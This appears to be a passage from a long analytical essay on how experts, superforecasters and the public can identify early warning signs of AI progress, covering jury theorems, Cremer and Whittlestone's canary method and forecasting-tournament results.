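The oldest mathematical argument for asking more people is a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose that 11 people vote on a question with two possible answers, that each has probability *q* of being right, and that their errors are independent. The majority is right if at least six of them are:

$$P(\text{majority right}) = \sum_{k=6}^{11} \binom{11}{k} q^k (1-q)^{11-k}$$

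If 11 people vote independently and each is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 75% of the time. With 101 voters, this rises to about 98%. But if each voter is right only 40% of the time, the majority of 11 voters is right only about 25% of the time, and adding voters makes it even less likely to be right.

The theorem doesn't always favour the larger group. A majority vote among eleven people who are each right 60% of the time is correct about as often as one expert who is right 75% of the time. Three such experts, judging independently, would reach a correct majority in about 84% of cases, and it would take 25 of the less accurate voters to match them. If experts are much better at a question, adding a few more of them may take fewer resources than consulting a crowd.

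Independence is the assumption most likely to fail. If all 11 voters copy their answer from the same newspaper, they are no more reliable than the newspaper. Shared evidence can also mislead people who think for themselves. Suppose the public evidence about AI points the wrong way one time in five, and each voter is right 70% of the time when the evidence is sound and 20% of the time when it misleads. Each voter is still right 60% of the time overall. The majority of a huge crowd would be right about 80% of the time, and adding more voters could not improve on that.

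*Jury Theorems*, by Dietrich and Spiekermann, finds a fundamental tension between the theorem's two main conditions, competence and independence. This may be because people often become competent by reading the same reports and listening to the same teachers, which also gives them the same blind spots. Dietrich and Spiekermann conclude that huge groups appear infallible only because of unjustified assumptions, but they accept that larger groups are more reliable.

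The theorem also assumes that the question has a correct answer. It could apply to whether AI will be able to do a bookkeeper's job by 2028, but not to whether lost jobs deserve more attention than election fraud, unless that question also has an objectively correct answer.

For numerical guesses there is an exact result, which the social scientist Scott Page calls the diversity prediction theorem. Let the guesses be *x₁* to *xₙ*, their average *x̄* and the truth *T*:

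$$(\bar{x}-T)^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-T)^2 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-\bar{x})^2$$

The squared error of the group's average guess equals the average squared error of the individuals minus the variance of their guesses. To prove this, write each person's error as the difference between their guess and the group average plus the difference between the group average and the truth. When we square this and average over everyone, the cross terms cancel because the differences from the group average sum to zero.

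The theorem guarantees that the group's average is at least as accurate as its typical member. It doesn't guarantee that the group is accurate. Imagine three people guessing what score, in per cent, AI will get on a test next year:

| Guesses | Truth | Average squared individual error | Spread | Squared group error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30, 50, 70 | 94 | 2,203 | 267 | 1,936 |
| 40, 60, 80 | 60 | 267 | 267 | 0 |

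The spread is the same in both rows. In the second row the high and low guesses cancel out, but in the first everybody guessed too low, so averaging could not fix the error. The person who guessed 70 did much better than the group, with a squared error of 576, but nobody could have known that in advance without some record of past forecasts.

If a fourth person joins the first group and guesses 90, the group's squared error falls from 1,936 to 1,156, but a guess of 10 raises it to 2,916. The spread increases to 500 in either case. Adding people who disagree therefore helps only if they tend to be wrong in the other direction, or less wrong. Someone who organises a panel on AI should ask what the current experts are likely to miss and who would notice it, because a varied membership doesn't by itself reduce the group's error.

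### Whether diversity beats ability

Lu Hong and Scott Page went further in 2004 with a theorem about groups that search for solutions together. The theorem, which they summarised as "diversity trumps ability", has become one of the best-known arguments for including ordinary people.

Suppose, for example, that Ana, Ben and Chloe want a good test of whether AI can replace office staff. There are four possible tests, with quality scores of 0, 50, 60 and 100. Each person starts with one test, switches to a better one if they can think of one, and otherwise keeps the test they have.

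- Ana gets from 0 or 50 straight to 100, but she can't see how to improve on 60.
- Ben gets from 0 to 50 and from 60 to 100, but he is stuck at 50.
- Chloe can only get from 50 to 60.

Averaged over the four starting points, Ana reaches 90, Ben 75 and Chloe 55. Two people who think like Ana also reach 90, because they get stuck in the same place. Ben and Chloe are each weaker searchers than Ana, but together they always reach 100. Starting from 0, for example, Ben finds the test worth 50, Chloe improves it to 60, and Ben takes it to 100.

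The theorem generalises this. It assumes that no single person always finds the best solution, but that somebody in the population can improve on any solution short of the best. It also assumes that one person is better on average than everyone else, and that everybody recognises a better solution. Under these assumptions, a random group does better than a group of the same size made up of the best performers from a very large pool, provided the groups are big enough and the pool is much bigger. This is because the pool is so large that copies of the single best person fill the top group, while the random group contains somebody who can help at each point where others get stuck.

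The political theorist Hélène Landemore used this result to defend democracy. Nobody knows beforehand which perspectives a problem will require, so it is safer to include many people. According to Cremer and Kemp, she argues that inclusive democracies will on average make better choices than oligarchies or even a wise few. Cremer and Kemp themselves write that a diverse group "will show greater accuracy than a less diverse group". This is too strong, because Hong and Page showed only that a diverse group can do better, under assumptions that may not hold.

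The mathematician Abigail Thompson (2014), in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*, called Hong and Page's arguments "fundamentally flawed" and an example of the misuse of mathematics in the social sciences. Kuehn, in *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy*, replied that her criticisms are "incorrect, misleading, or irrelevant to the validity of the theorem", and that she doesn't appreciate how social scientists use mathematics. But he thought her discussion of randomisation had considerable value for the debate about democracy.

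Even if Kuehn is right about the theorem's validity, its conclusion depends heavily on its assumptions. Ana and Ben would also have reached 100 together. An organiser who can choose people with complementary strengths doesn't need to sacrifice ability, and could find plenty of variety among economists, biologists and security experts without inviting laypeople. The theorem counts against choosing experts who all think alike, but it doesn't favour citizens over experts.

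Random selection matters because it brings the missing perspective into the group. A company that chooses which critics to invite isn't selecting at random, and people who volunteer comments on a website aren't a random sample either. But a lottery can easily miss rare knowledge. If one person in a thousand knows something crucial, a random group of 100 has only about a 10% chance of including anyone who knows it. Organisers who need, for example, a nurse who has worked with diagnostic software should probably recruit one directly.

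Hong and Page's model assumes that everyone recognises a better solution, and this assumption is a bigger problem for warning signs. People can often see that one computer program runs faster than another, but they will have to wait years to find out whether one indicator predicts mass unemployment better than another. People who care about jobs and people who care about elections may not even agree on what would make an indicator better. The model therefore fits best when a group is proposing indicators for an outcome that everybody has already agreed to watch. A long list of ideas from varied people is then useful even if most of the ideas are bad, as long as somebody can weed out the bad ones.

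### What the public doesn't know

The strongest objection to involving the public is that most people know too little. The philosopher Jason Brennan made the general case in *Against Democracy* (2016). He argues that citizens are entitled to have important political decisions made competently and in good faith, just as a defendant is entitled to a jury that considers the evidence and doesn't decide out of prejudice. He thinks many voters fail this standard, and that their errors don't cancel out because they are systematic.

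On AI, the public seems to do badly on both counts. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) cites repeated findings that people without technical training have a poor grasp of how AI works. They rely on metaphors, "folk theories" and cues from elites. If a hundred people all got their idea of AI from the same films and the same few chief executives, their guesses will be wrong in the same direction, as in the first row of the table above, and asking another thousand won't correct the error.

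Brennan's objection is strongest against opinion polls and elections. A voter among millions has almost no chance of changing the result, and so has little reason to spend a weekend reading about time horizons. A member of a 100-person panel has far more influence, and the organisers can provide time, pay and teaching. Cremer and Whittlestone add that non-experts often learn the subject quickly and have relevant knowledge as users of a technology. A bookkeeper may also know more about what happens in an office when managers introduce a language model than the person who trained it.

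The present arrangement also has trouble meeting the demand for competence and good faith. A machine learning researcher has no special competence in deciding how many lost jobs would justify delaying a medicine. A company that profits from a release has a reason to judge the evidence leniently, even if its staff are honest. Applying Brennan's standard would keep untrained citizens from estimating *p*, but it would also stop companies from choosing *F* and *M* for everyone else.

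These arguments do not show that a panel would learn enough in practice, or that anyone would listen to it in time. Both depend on how particular panels and institutions perform.

### What the experts take for granted

Cremer and Kemp doubt that experts on catastrophic risk should have the last word, because the field's basic definitions contain contested values. They concentrate on what they call the "techno-utopian approach", which combines three ideas:

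- Humanity should explore becoming something more than human.
- The best outcome is the one with the largest total of well-being.
- The effects of our actions on the distant future matter most.

Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who did most to found the field, counted a permanent failure to reach "technological maturity" as an existential catastrophe. His definition covers both a nuclear war that kills everyone and a future in which people live sustainably and equitably for a billion years without much new technology.

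The definition determines which warning signs people look for. Someone who accepts Bostrom's definition might see a long halt to AI development as a disaster, while someone who rejects it might want one. Cremer and Kemp argue that few people share the techno-utopian view. In one survey, fewer than a quarter of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of theories that includes total utilitarianism. A 2007 survey of 760 members of the World Transhumanist Association found that 90% were male. Cremer and Kemp concede that an unrepresentative view isn't necessarily wrong, but they think it is risky to rely on one alone.

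Cremer and Kemp also worry about extreme responses to the risk. Bostrom has discussed a world in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, so that officials can stop anyone who tries to use a technology to destroy civilisation. Some people would accept this to avoid extinction, while others would consider it a catastrophe in itself. Cremer and Kemp think democratic approval would guard against extreme measures. As evidence, they say that democracies prevent famines and make war less likely, and that the public is reluctant to use nuclear weapons.

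That evidence is about electorates and governments, and it doesn't show that citizens can recognise a warning sign. Cremer and Kemp also note that many people consider the public far too cautious about nuclear power and genetically modified organisms. Under the threshold rule, a more cautious group sets a lower threshold, so it misses fewer warning signs but raises more false alarms. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm the false alarms do.

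The most substantial comment on the forum post was that Cremer and Kemp assert more than they argue. The commenter complained that they ignore the standard answers to their criticisms and do not give the case for "differential" development, which means speeding up protective technologies and slowing down dangerous ones. Another commenter answered that Cremer and Kemp don't need to prove the dominant view wrong to show that a lack of diversity does harm. This seems right for the choice of outcomes and responses, where their argument is most persuasive. It is less persuasive for the discovery of dangers, because a small and unusual group can notice a danger before anybody else takes it seriously. A wider process should therefore add to such a group's suggestions without being able to suppress them.

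Fisher and Severini challenge experts on a question that seems more factual, namely whether AI will transform society at all. They argue that disagreement about this depends largely on three questions that technical knowledge can't answer:

1. Is intelligence possible without biology, and could we recognise it?
2. How far ahead can anyone sensibly predict technology?
3. Will innovation accelerate, continue steadily or slow down?

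Both forecasters of accelerating progress and their critics have made predictions that failed. In 1909 the historian Henry Adams extended what he took to be a law of accelerating progress and concluded that technological change would shoot up towards infinity by 2025 at the latest. In 2005 Theodore Modis, a critic of such forecasts, fitted an S-shaped curve to internet use and expected it to level off at around 72%. In the United States it has since passed 90%.

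Surveys of experts may not avoid this problem. In his influential *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom based his expectations for human-level AI on such surveys. Fisher and Severini report that a more recent one had a response rate of 31%, and that about 68% of its respondents came from conferences run by the survey's creators. People who attend a conference on human-level AI probably already think it is worth discussing. Their answers may be closer to one judgement repeated many times than to the independent judgements that Condorcet's theorem requires.

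There is a good reply to Fisher and Severini, but it depends on defining transformative AI as AI with large effects that are hard to reverse. An AI that does most office work would be transformative whether or not philosophers agreed that it was intelligent, so Fisher and Severini's first question is mostly irrelevant. A forecast for the next two years also doesn't require a theory of all technological history. METR's time horizon has doubled roughly every 129 days since 2023, and anyone who assumed that progress would soon stall has been wrong so far. On short timescales, the people who measure AI can also answer part of the third question.

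But we can't learn from measurements how long the trend will last. In its early stages, an S-shaped curve is almost identical to an exponential one. When it has reached 5% of its ceiling, it lies only 5% below the exponential curve it first followed. Systematic errors in METR's figures for how long tasks take people could shift its time horizons by a factor of 2.3, so nobody could detect a 5% gap. To guess where the ceiling might be, it would help to ask people who know about obstacles outside the laboratory, such as power supply, medical trials or the habits of a large bureaucracy.

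Fisher and Severini want to bring in more philosophers, historians and political theorists, but don't propose including lay citizens. They accept that the public has good reason to defer to experts on technical questions. They also doubt that their three questions can ever be fully answered, so the new experts might make the estimates better reflect the uncertainty without making them more precise. Suppose a panel hears the historians and widens its estimate for the city's clerical jobs from 20% to a range of 5% to 60%. The clerks' threshold of 10% and the taxpayers' threshold of 50% both fall inside that range. The added expertise would make it harder to say what the city should do, and the decision would depend even more on how residents weigh a false alarm against a miss.

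## An expert method for finding warning signs, with citizens brought in afterwards

If the theory is right, affected people are most useful for choosing which outcomes to worry about, and varied experts for proposing indicators. Cremer and Whittlestone designed a procedure that involves both groups in the opposite order. Experts first look for warning signs, and citizens then debate what the experts found.

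They call such a sign a canary, after the birds that coal miners used to detect bad air. A canary is a milestone on which many later milestones depend. For example, if an AI that could remember a case for months would soon be able to do many other kinds of office work, the ability to remember for that long would be a canary.

Existing surveys asked experts when AI would reach a given level, but not why they disagreed or what would change their minds. Other projects tracked dozens of test scores without working out which ones mattered most for society. Some forecasters had noticed these gaps. In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020) asked 15 experts what the field should work on. The highest priorities included making forecasts useful for action and checking the quality of performance measures.

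### From a feared event to a canary

The procedure starts from an event that somebody has already chosen, such as the automation of a wide range of jobs. The organisers decide which kinds of expertise bear on it and then take three steps:

1. Experts name milestones on the way to the event. The organisers might collect these in interviews and then survey a much larger group to see which ones most experts accept.
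2. Experts draw arrows between the milestones. An arrow from A to B means, at a minimum, that progress on A allows further progress on B. The organisers can also give it a stricter meaning, for example that B is impossible without A. Experts may draw separate graphs and merge them in a moderated discussion, or draw one together and vote if they can't agree.
3. Experts pick out the canaries. These are milestones with many outgoing arrows, or bottlenecks, meaning milestones that are the only way to reach an important later one. How many arrows count as "many" is up to the experts and organisers.

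Cremer and Whittlestone expect such milestones to exist because abilities often build on one another. In human evolution, an early musical form of communication may have made grammar possible. In AI, a few general techniques for training many-layered networks arguably led to rapid progress in image recognition, translation and speech recognition.

The organisers would ask a machine learning researcher what the methods she uses every day can't do. They would then turn each limitation into a milestone, so "the model forgets what it learned last week" becomes "the model retains what it learns". They would not ask her directly for the milestones on the way to human-level AI, because nobody has reached it and the question doesn't draw on her expertise.

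They also want psychologists, philosophers, evolutionary biologists and experts on animal cognition in the group. Psychologists can point out human abilities they find missing in machines. Developmental psychologists and biologists know the order in which abilities appear in children and animals, which helps with drawing the arrows. This evidence could mislead, though, because machines don't have to follow the same order. Computers could multiply large numbers decades before they could reliably recognise a cat, whereas children learn to recognise cats first.

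### Two illustrations

Cremer and Whittlestone describe two uses of the method but carried out neither in full. The first concerns AI that manipulates voters. The organisers would begin by interviewing people who try to influence elections online, such as campaign managers, consulting firms that work abroad, and government staff who run fake accounts. These people know which technical problems still hold them back, although some would have good reason not to answer honestly.

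Suppose they reply that voters stop chatting once they notice they are talking to a bot. Better language processing would then make manipulation easier. In a workshop, specialists in language processing, developmental linguists and evolutionary biologists would list the missing language skills and draw the graph. The canary might be sentiment analysis, the recognition of feelings or opinions in a text. Regulators could then monitor research on it or restrict access.

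This example is outdated. Language models now learn sentiment analysis as a by-product of their general training, so a regulator could hardly restrict that skill on its own.

The second illustration concerns high-level machine intelligence, which Cremer and Whittlestone define as AI that performs like an average adult on the key cognitive measures required for economically relevant tasks. It uses real interviews from *Deep limitations?* (2021), for which Cremer asked 25 experts what prevents deep learning, the technique behind today's AI models, from reaching that level. They named 40 limitations. Sixteen of the experts worked in machine learning, computer science or engineering, and the rest were philosophers, mathematicians, cognitive psychologists and computational neuroscientists, so the group was closer to the AI field than the one the method recommends.

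The experts' part ended with the interviews. Cremer and Whittlestone drew the arrows themselves and call the result "far from definitive". Their graph suggested three canaries:

- **Representations that allow variable binding and disentanglement.** The system can break its input into parts, attach symbols to them and recombine them. Someone who understands "Ana paid Ben" in this way also understands "Ben paid Ana". The canary has arrows to grammar, mathematical reasoning, concept formation and flexible memory, among others.
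- **Flexible memory.** The system can store knowledge, find it again and use it in new tasks.
- **Positing unobservables.** The system can use concepts that aren't visible in a scene, such as a number or somebody's intention.

They explain the arrows for flexible memory one by one. It depends on compact representations, because storing every detail of the input would be impractical. It has five outgoing arrows:

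| Flexible memory leads to | Reason |
|---|---|
| Reinterpreting old data | The system has to retrieve what it stored and alter it |
| Learning from changing data | It has to modify earlier data as new data arrives |
| Learning continually | The same reason |
| Coping with environments where rewards come late | It has to remember which past actions paid off |
| Reasoning by analogy | It has to compare a new case with stored ones |

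The second and third arrows have the same justification, so one could argue that they lead to a single milestone, which would leave flexible memory with four arrows. Cremer and Whittlestone acknowledge that several of the 34 milestones in their appendix may overlap. The number of arrows therefore depends partly on how finely the experts divide up abilities, and not only on AI itself.

### How the canary depends on who draws the graph

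An invented example shows how much the choice of people can matter. Suppose an insurer wants early warning that AI could do most of its claims work. Its AI experts list six milestones:

- A: remembering a case for months
- B: talking on the phone as well as a person does
- C: working through a long claim
- D: negotiating a settlement
- E: handling a complaint from start to finish
- F: improving the office's rules after a series of complaints

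The experts draw the arrows A→C, A→D, A→E, B→E and E→F. A is the canary because it has three outgoing arrows, while B and E have one each. E is a bottleneck for F, so it would be a second canary if F were important enough. The insurer starts to follow research on AI memory.

It then invites some claims handlers and customers. A claims handler points out that the staff negotiate most settlements by phone, so the group adds the arrow B→D. The customers add two harms that the experts hadn't considered. Fraudsters could imitate policyholders (G), and automated sales calls could talk lonely people into buying cover they don't need (H). Both depend on convincing speech, so the group draws B→G and B→H.

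| Milestone | Outgoing arrows in the experts' graph | Outgoing arrows in the wider group's graph |
|---|---|---|
| A: memory | 3 | 3 |
| B: phone conversation | 1 | 4 |
| E: complaints | 1 | 1 |

B is now the leading canary, and the insurer should pay more attention to AI's conversational skills. Nothing about AI has changed.

The claims handler corrected a factual mistake, but that alone would have given B only two arrows, fewer than A. B moved ahead because of the customers' two harms, which reflect what customers care about. Under Cremer and Whittlestone's rules, these harms wouldn't count, because later milestones have to be prerequisites for the chosen event, and insurance fraud is not a step towards automating claims work. Inviting customers to help draw the graph therefore achieves little unless they can also change the event.

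Counting arrows also gives every later milestone equal weight. A canary that leads to three minor conveniences would rank above one that leads to a single disaster. The experts can correct for this when they decide which milestones are "significant", but then they are making a value judgement on everyone's behalf.

### When citizens join

Citizens join the process after experts have identified the canaries. Cremer and Whittlestone think a specific warning sign gives people something concrete to discuss, and they suggest consulting people who are especially likely to be affected. Governments, research groups or AI companies could organise the discussions.

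They put the experts first for a practical reason. The public has limited time for such discussions and governments have limited money, so it makes sense to find out first which developments people can still influence. Few people would want to debate technical topics such as variable binding. But this order also means that the experts decide what the citizens will debate. The insurer's customers would discuss what should happen when AI can remember a case for months, and might never learn that the way the AI talks on the phone was a bigger threat to them.

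Cremer and Whittlestone concede much of this. Their method requires an event of concern but doesn't help users choose one or decide which of several to prioritize. They suggest that affected citizens could identify the initial concerns and experts could then look for the relevant canaries. They add that processes with more interaction between experts and citizens might work even better.

This concession comes near the end of the paper, but it is important because the event determines which experts the organisers invite and which arrows count. The method may bring citizens in late partly because it began as a monitoring tool. The abstract of an earlier workshop version, *Canaries in Technology Mines* (2020), presents the method as a way to monitor future risks and doesn't mention democracy.

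The method can also use practical knowledge from outside science, since the voter example starts with people who run campaigns. The example leaves out the voters, who might know which messages they find hardest to resist. An organiser looking for canaries for office automation could interview bookkeepers in the same way, before any machine learning researcher sees the list.

### Has AI reached flexible memory?

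Almost six years after Cremer and Whittlestone published their three canaries, it should be possible to check one of them. Flexible memory is the best candidate, because they describe it in the most detail and researchers have since tested AI's memory in several ways, though the results conflict.

*A Definition of AGI* (2025) scores AI models on a range of human cognitive abilities. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 57% overall, but models at the time scored near 0% on storing long-term memories. They compensated by processing a very large amount of text at once and by searching external documents. The paper treats these as workarounds that can make AI look closer to human-level intelligence than it is. By this standard, AI had not reached flexible memory in October 2025.

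*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), by contrast, assesses how well a system keeps track of information over time, whatever mechanism it uses, so a model that relied on good notes could do well. It treats forgetting something as a memory failure, but failing to update a fact the system can recall as a learning failure. Cremer and Whittlestone's flexible memory includes both recall and updating, so a model could pass the memory part of this framework without reaching the canary.

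More recent models have begun to learn from practice. In *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans*, Ou describes an Epoch AI test in which models play the same board game ten times. Two versions of Google's Gemini 4 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 were the first to improve substantially, almost as much as people did. That looks a lot like storing and reusing knowledge, at least within one game.

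A test called Continual-ARC is less encouraging. The blog post *Told what to keep, they keep it* (2026) describes how three AI agents worked on small puzzles that came back later in a changed form. Each wrong answer or demonstration used up part of a budget, so a useful memory should have helped the agents use less of it the second time. The notes the agents chose to keep saved them almost nothing. One agent's notes reached the model practically every time but contained only general advice. When the testers told the agents to keep one working program per puzzle, the agents saved between 17% and 62% of what they could have saved by learning.

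So these agents could store and reuse knowledge, but they were bad at choosing what to store. Whether that counts as flexible memory depends on which of Cremer and Whittlestone's descriptions you use. With help, the agents could arguably store, recognise and reuse knowledge, which is what the main text requires, but they mostly couldn't recognise which information was reusable, which is what the appendix requires.

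In 2026, one can defend answering "yes", "no" or "partly" to whether AI has reached this canary. This is a serious weakness in a warning sign, because people can choose the strictest test to delay a response or the easiest to hurry it. Two people drew the graph as an illustration, so it would be unfair to blame the whole method for its flaws. But a better graph would not have solved this problem, because the method has no step in which anyone writes down how to tell that AI has reached a canary, apart from a remark that linguists and biologists could suggest suitable benchmarks.

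### Did the canaries leave time to prepare?

Cremer and Whittlestone assume that a canary leaves some time to prepare. Nobody can measure the delay between the flexible memory canary and what followed without an agreed date for that canary, but the delay can be calculated under different assumptions.

Suppose Epoch's board game result marks the arrival of flexible memory. Fable 5.2 was one of the models that learned from practice, but it failed to meet Epoch's standard for an employee when Hong tested it on real work. If that standard is a fair stand-in for high-level machine intelligence, there is some delay between the canary and high-level machine intelligence, though we don't yet know how long. But learning over ten games is also evidence of continual learning, one of the milestones that flexible memory was supposed to make possible. The same test revealed both, so there was no delay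 between the canary and that milestone.

The canary about representations did even worse as a warning. Its arrows lead to grammar and mathematical reasoning, and today's models plainly have both. If the arrows mean that AI must reach the canary before it can gain these abilities, then either AI did reach it first, or the arrows were wrong and the models found another route. Even if AI did reach it first, people noticed the grammatical sentences without needing to settle whether the models could bind variables. If the arrows mean only that progress on the canary allows progress on the other abilities, they are compatible with both possibilities, and it is hard to see what could refute them.

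Some interviewees had doubted these arrows. The more optimistic ones thought that deep learning could acquire grammar and disentangled representations without a new insight, or that these weren't essential to intelligence. But the graph presented the limitations that experts had named as milestones on the path, without showing this disagreement. It would have been a better guide if it had marked the disputed arrows.

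The interviews also took place in 2019 and early 2020, before OpenAI released GPT-3, which showed how much language models could gain from scale. Asking about the limits of current methods keeps experts within their expertise, but the list they produce is out of date as soon as those methods change. Anyone using this approach today would probably have to redraw the graph every few months.

### Replies on uncertainty, false alarms and faster research

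Cremer and Whittlestone expect mistakes in the graphs, so they recommend marking uncertain arrows, revising the graph as research advances, and relying most on connections that a varied group accepts. They also expect narrow questions about near-term applications to produce more reliable graphs than broad questions about human-level intelligence.

Their main reply is that without a shared graph, governments would either not prepare at all or rely on individual scholars' guesses, which Cremer and Whittlestone expect to be wrong more often. Researchers already make unstated assumptions about the future whenever they choose a project, and drawing the arrows makes those assumptions visible. This is a real advantage over a survey, since the claims handler could point to the missing arrow B→D but not to a mistake in an average of 300 predicted dates. Cremer and Whittlestone agree that only trials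 can settle whether the graphs are more accurate.

A wrong canary can draw money and attention away from something more important. The low bar they favour reduces this danger. In the insurance example, a bar of two arrows would have put B on the list as soon as the claims handler spoke up, even if nobody had thought of the harms to customers. But the method is meant to help people with limited time decide what to watch. With 34 milestones, a low bar could easily produce a dozen canaries, and organisers would then need another way to choose among them.

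Cremer and Whittlestone also worry that the method could speed up the developments it is supposed to warn about. A graph showing which milestones unlock many others is also a good plan for reaching them. Cremer's earlier study had already used the interviews this way, offering the experts' disagreements as the basis for a research agenda to overcome the limits of deep learning. Cremer and Whittlestone advise organisers to be cautious, but think the chance to discuss AI's effects in advance probably outweighs the risk.

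That seems right for flexible memory. AI companies know their models forget things, and a graph by outsiders would hardly change their plans. The argument is less convincing for voter manipulation, where a list of the remaining technical problems could help a newcomer who doesn't know them yet. Organisers could publish the canaries for such topics and keep the detailed interviews private, although citizens would then find it harder to challenge the experts' choices.

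### Later use

No published study appears to have carried out the whole method since 2021, though researchers do know about it. For example, *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (2023), a review of techniques from other dangerous industries, cites the paper. Expert studies of AI have mostly used other designs.

The most common related method is the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers and then revise their own. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) mentions a review of 13 Delphi studies on the future of AI from 2014 to 2024. It also describes a panel that repeatedly questions the same experts to see who changes their mind when new evidence appears. Such a panel would be useful for canaries too, since it would show which arrows experts had erased after a year.

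The step that Cremer and Whittlestone left out has received some attention. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Delphi study, 272 experts from many countries judged which AI risks deserve priority. The contributors include people from a bank, an insurance business and an animal welfare programme, so the group extends well beyond machine learning researchers. But they are still professionals, and the experts' priorities are not evidence of what the public would put first.

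The work and expense involved may be one reason nobody has taken up the full method. Cremer and Whittlestone warn that a single graph can take as much work as a full scientific research project. Participants at a workshop described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) complained that experts are scarce and expensive, and that few know both AI and a particular area of risk. Many wanted to find out whether language models could stand in for human experts, but some were concerned that nobody had properly validated the idea.

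A language model could draw a hundred graphs in an afternoon, and comparing them would be a quick way to find the arrows most worth debating. The graphs would not be independent opinions, because they would all come from the same training data. The model might also leave out B→D if no claims handler had written down that the staff settle most cases by phone.

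## How well experts, superforecasters and the public have forecast AI

The evidence on forecasts is much better than that on canaries, because researchers have asked experts, superforecasters and members of the public what would happen in AI by specific dates, then waited to see what did. The results apply mainly to one of the six tasks, estimating how likely an outcome is and how soon it might come.

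### The tournament of 2022

From June to October 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. About half of its 169 participants were superforecasters, and the others were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats and other dangers to humanity. Most superforecasters earned the title by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in a year of a US government forecasting contest. The questions in such contests are mostly geopolitical, such as who will win a foreign election, and can usually be answered within two years. A good record on these questions doesn't guarantee that someone can forecast technology.

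Participants first forecast alone. They then discussed the questions within their own group, experts with experts and superforecasters with superforecasters, then in mixed teams, and finally looked at other teams' forecasts. They could revise their forecasts at each stage, and the organisers paid prizes for explanations that teammates found useful. Clancy (2023) notes in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* that participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament.

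By mid-2025, the outcomes of 38 of the 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute, which organised the tournament, reports in *What did forecasters get right and wrong* that superforecasters were almost exactly as accurate as experts answering questions in their own field. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be chance. A sample of educated members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, roughly equivalent to the third percentile.

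The groups differed more on AI. The table shows the probability that each had given to what AI went on to achieve.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
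| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, but the experts were less surprised. If the four outcomes were independent, we could multiply the four ratios between the columns, and the evidence would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. But all four outcomes depended on the rapid improvement of language models, so they are closer to one test than to four, and a single ratio of 2 or 4 to 1 is probably a fairer measure of the evidence.

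The experts' lead on AI may also be partly due to a general optimism about technology. On two questions about climate technology, they were too optimistic and further off than the superforecasters. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. Someone who knew nothing about either field but always expected new technology to arrive quickly would have shown the same pattern.

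Individual forecasters in both groups did worse than two very simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. The organisers think the rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of all participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There is weak evidence that this median beat the no-change rule, but it didn't beat the trend rule.

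This suggests starting from an extrapolated trend when watching for warning signs, and asking people only for reasons to depart from it. People would still have to choose which trend to use, and a trend in METR's time horizon doesn't show how office work will change.

### Why a good record doesn't settle the larger risks

The tournament's main purpose was to estimate long-run dangers, and the groups disagreed widely about them. The median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100, from any cause, at 6%, and the median superforecaster at 1%. For extinction caused by AI, the AI experts said 3% and the superforecasters 0.38%. A government that had decided to act if the risk from AI reached 1% would therefore act on the experts' forecast but not on the superforecasters'. When Clancy used the tournament's figures to estimate whether faster science does more good than harm, his results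 depended on which group he believed.

Participants' accuracy on the 38 short-run questions had almost no correlation with their beliefs about long-run risk, so trusting the most accurate forecasters would not settle how large that risk is.

Long-run forecasts of rare events are also nearly impossible to score. A common measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability someone gave and what happened, where 1 means the event occurred and 0 means it didn't. Lower scores are better. If AI has not caused extinction by 2100, the experts' 3% will earn a score of 0.0009 and the superforecasters' 0.38% about 0.00001. Both are excellent, and a single mistake on an ordinary question would swamp the difference. (If AI has caused extinction, nobody will be keeping score.)

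Discussion didn't lead the groups to agree either. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side had materially changed the other's views after four months, although the organisers had paid people to be persuasive. The AI experts' median estimate of the probability of extinction from AI fell from 6% to 3%, but the superforecasters' estimate also fell, from 0.5% to 0.38%. Karger and colleagues suspect that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their existing views, since forecasts about 2100 couldn't be proved wrong soon enough to embarrass them. The people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years.

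The format may be partly to blame. In comments under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, one participant recalled waiting more than a week for feedback and forgetting the question by then. Another had wanted to set up calls to work out why participants disagreed. The participants were also not typical of their groups. According to other comments on the post, 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and about 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, in which worry about AI is common.

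A later project examined the disagreement more closely. Karger, the institute's research director, described it in a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. People worried about AI and people sceptical of the risk each spent 50 to 100 hours on the question and came to understand one another's arguments well. Their estimates of the risk by 2100 started about 25 percentage points apart. The organisers then looked for questions about events before 2030 whose answers might bring the two sides together. Learning the answer to the best of these questions would close the gap by only about one percentage point, on average.

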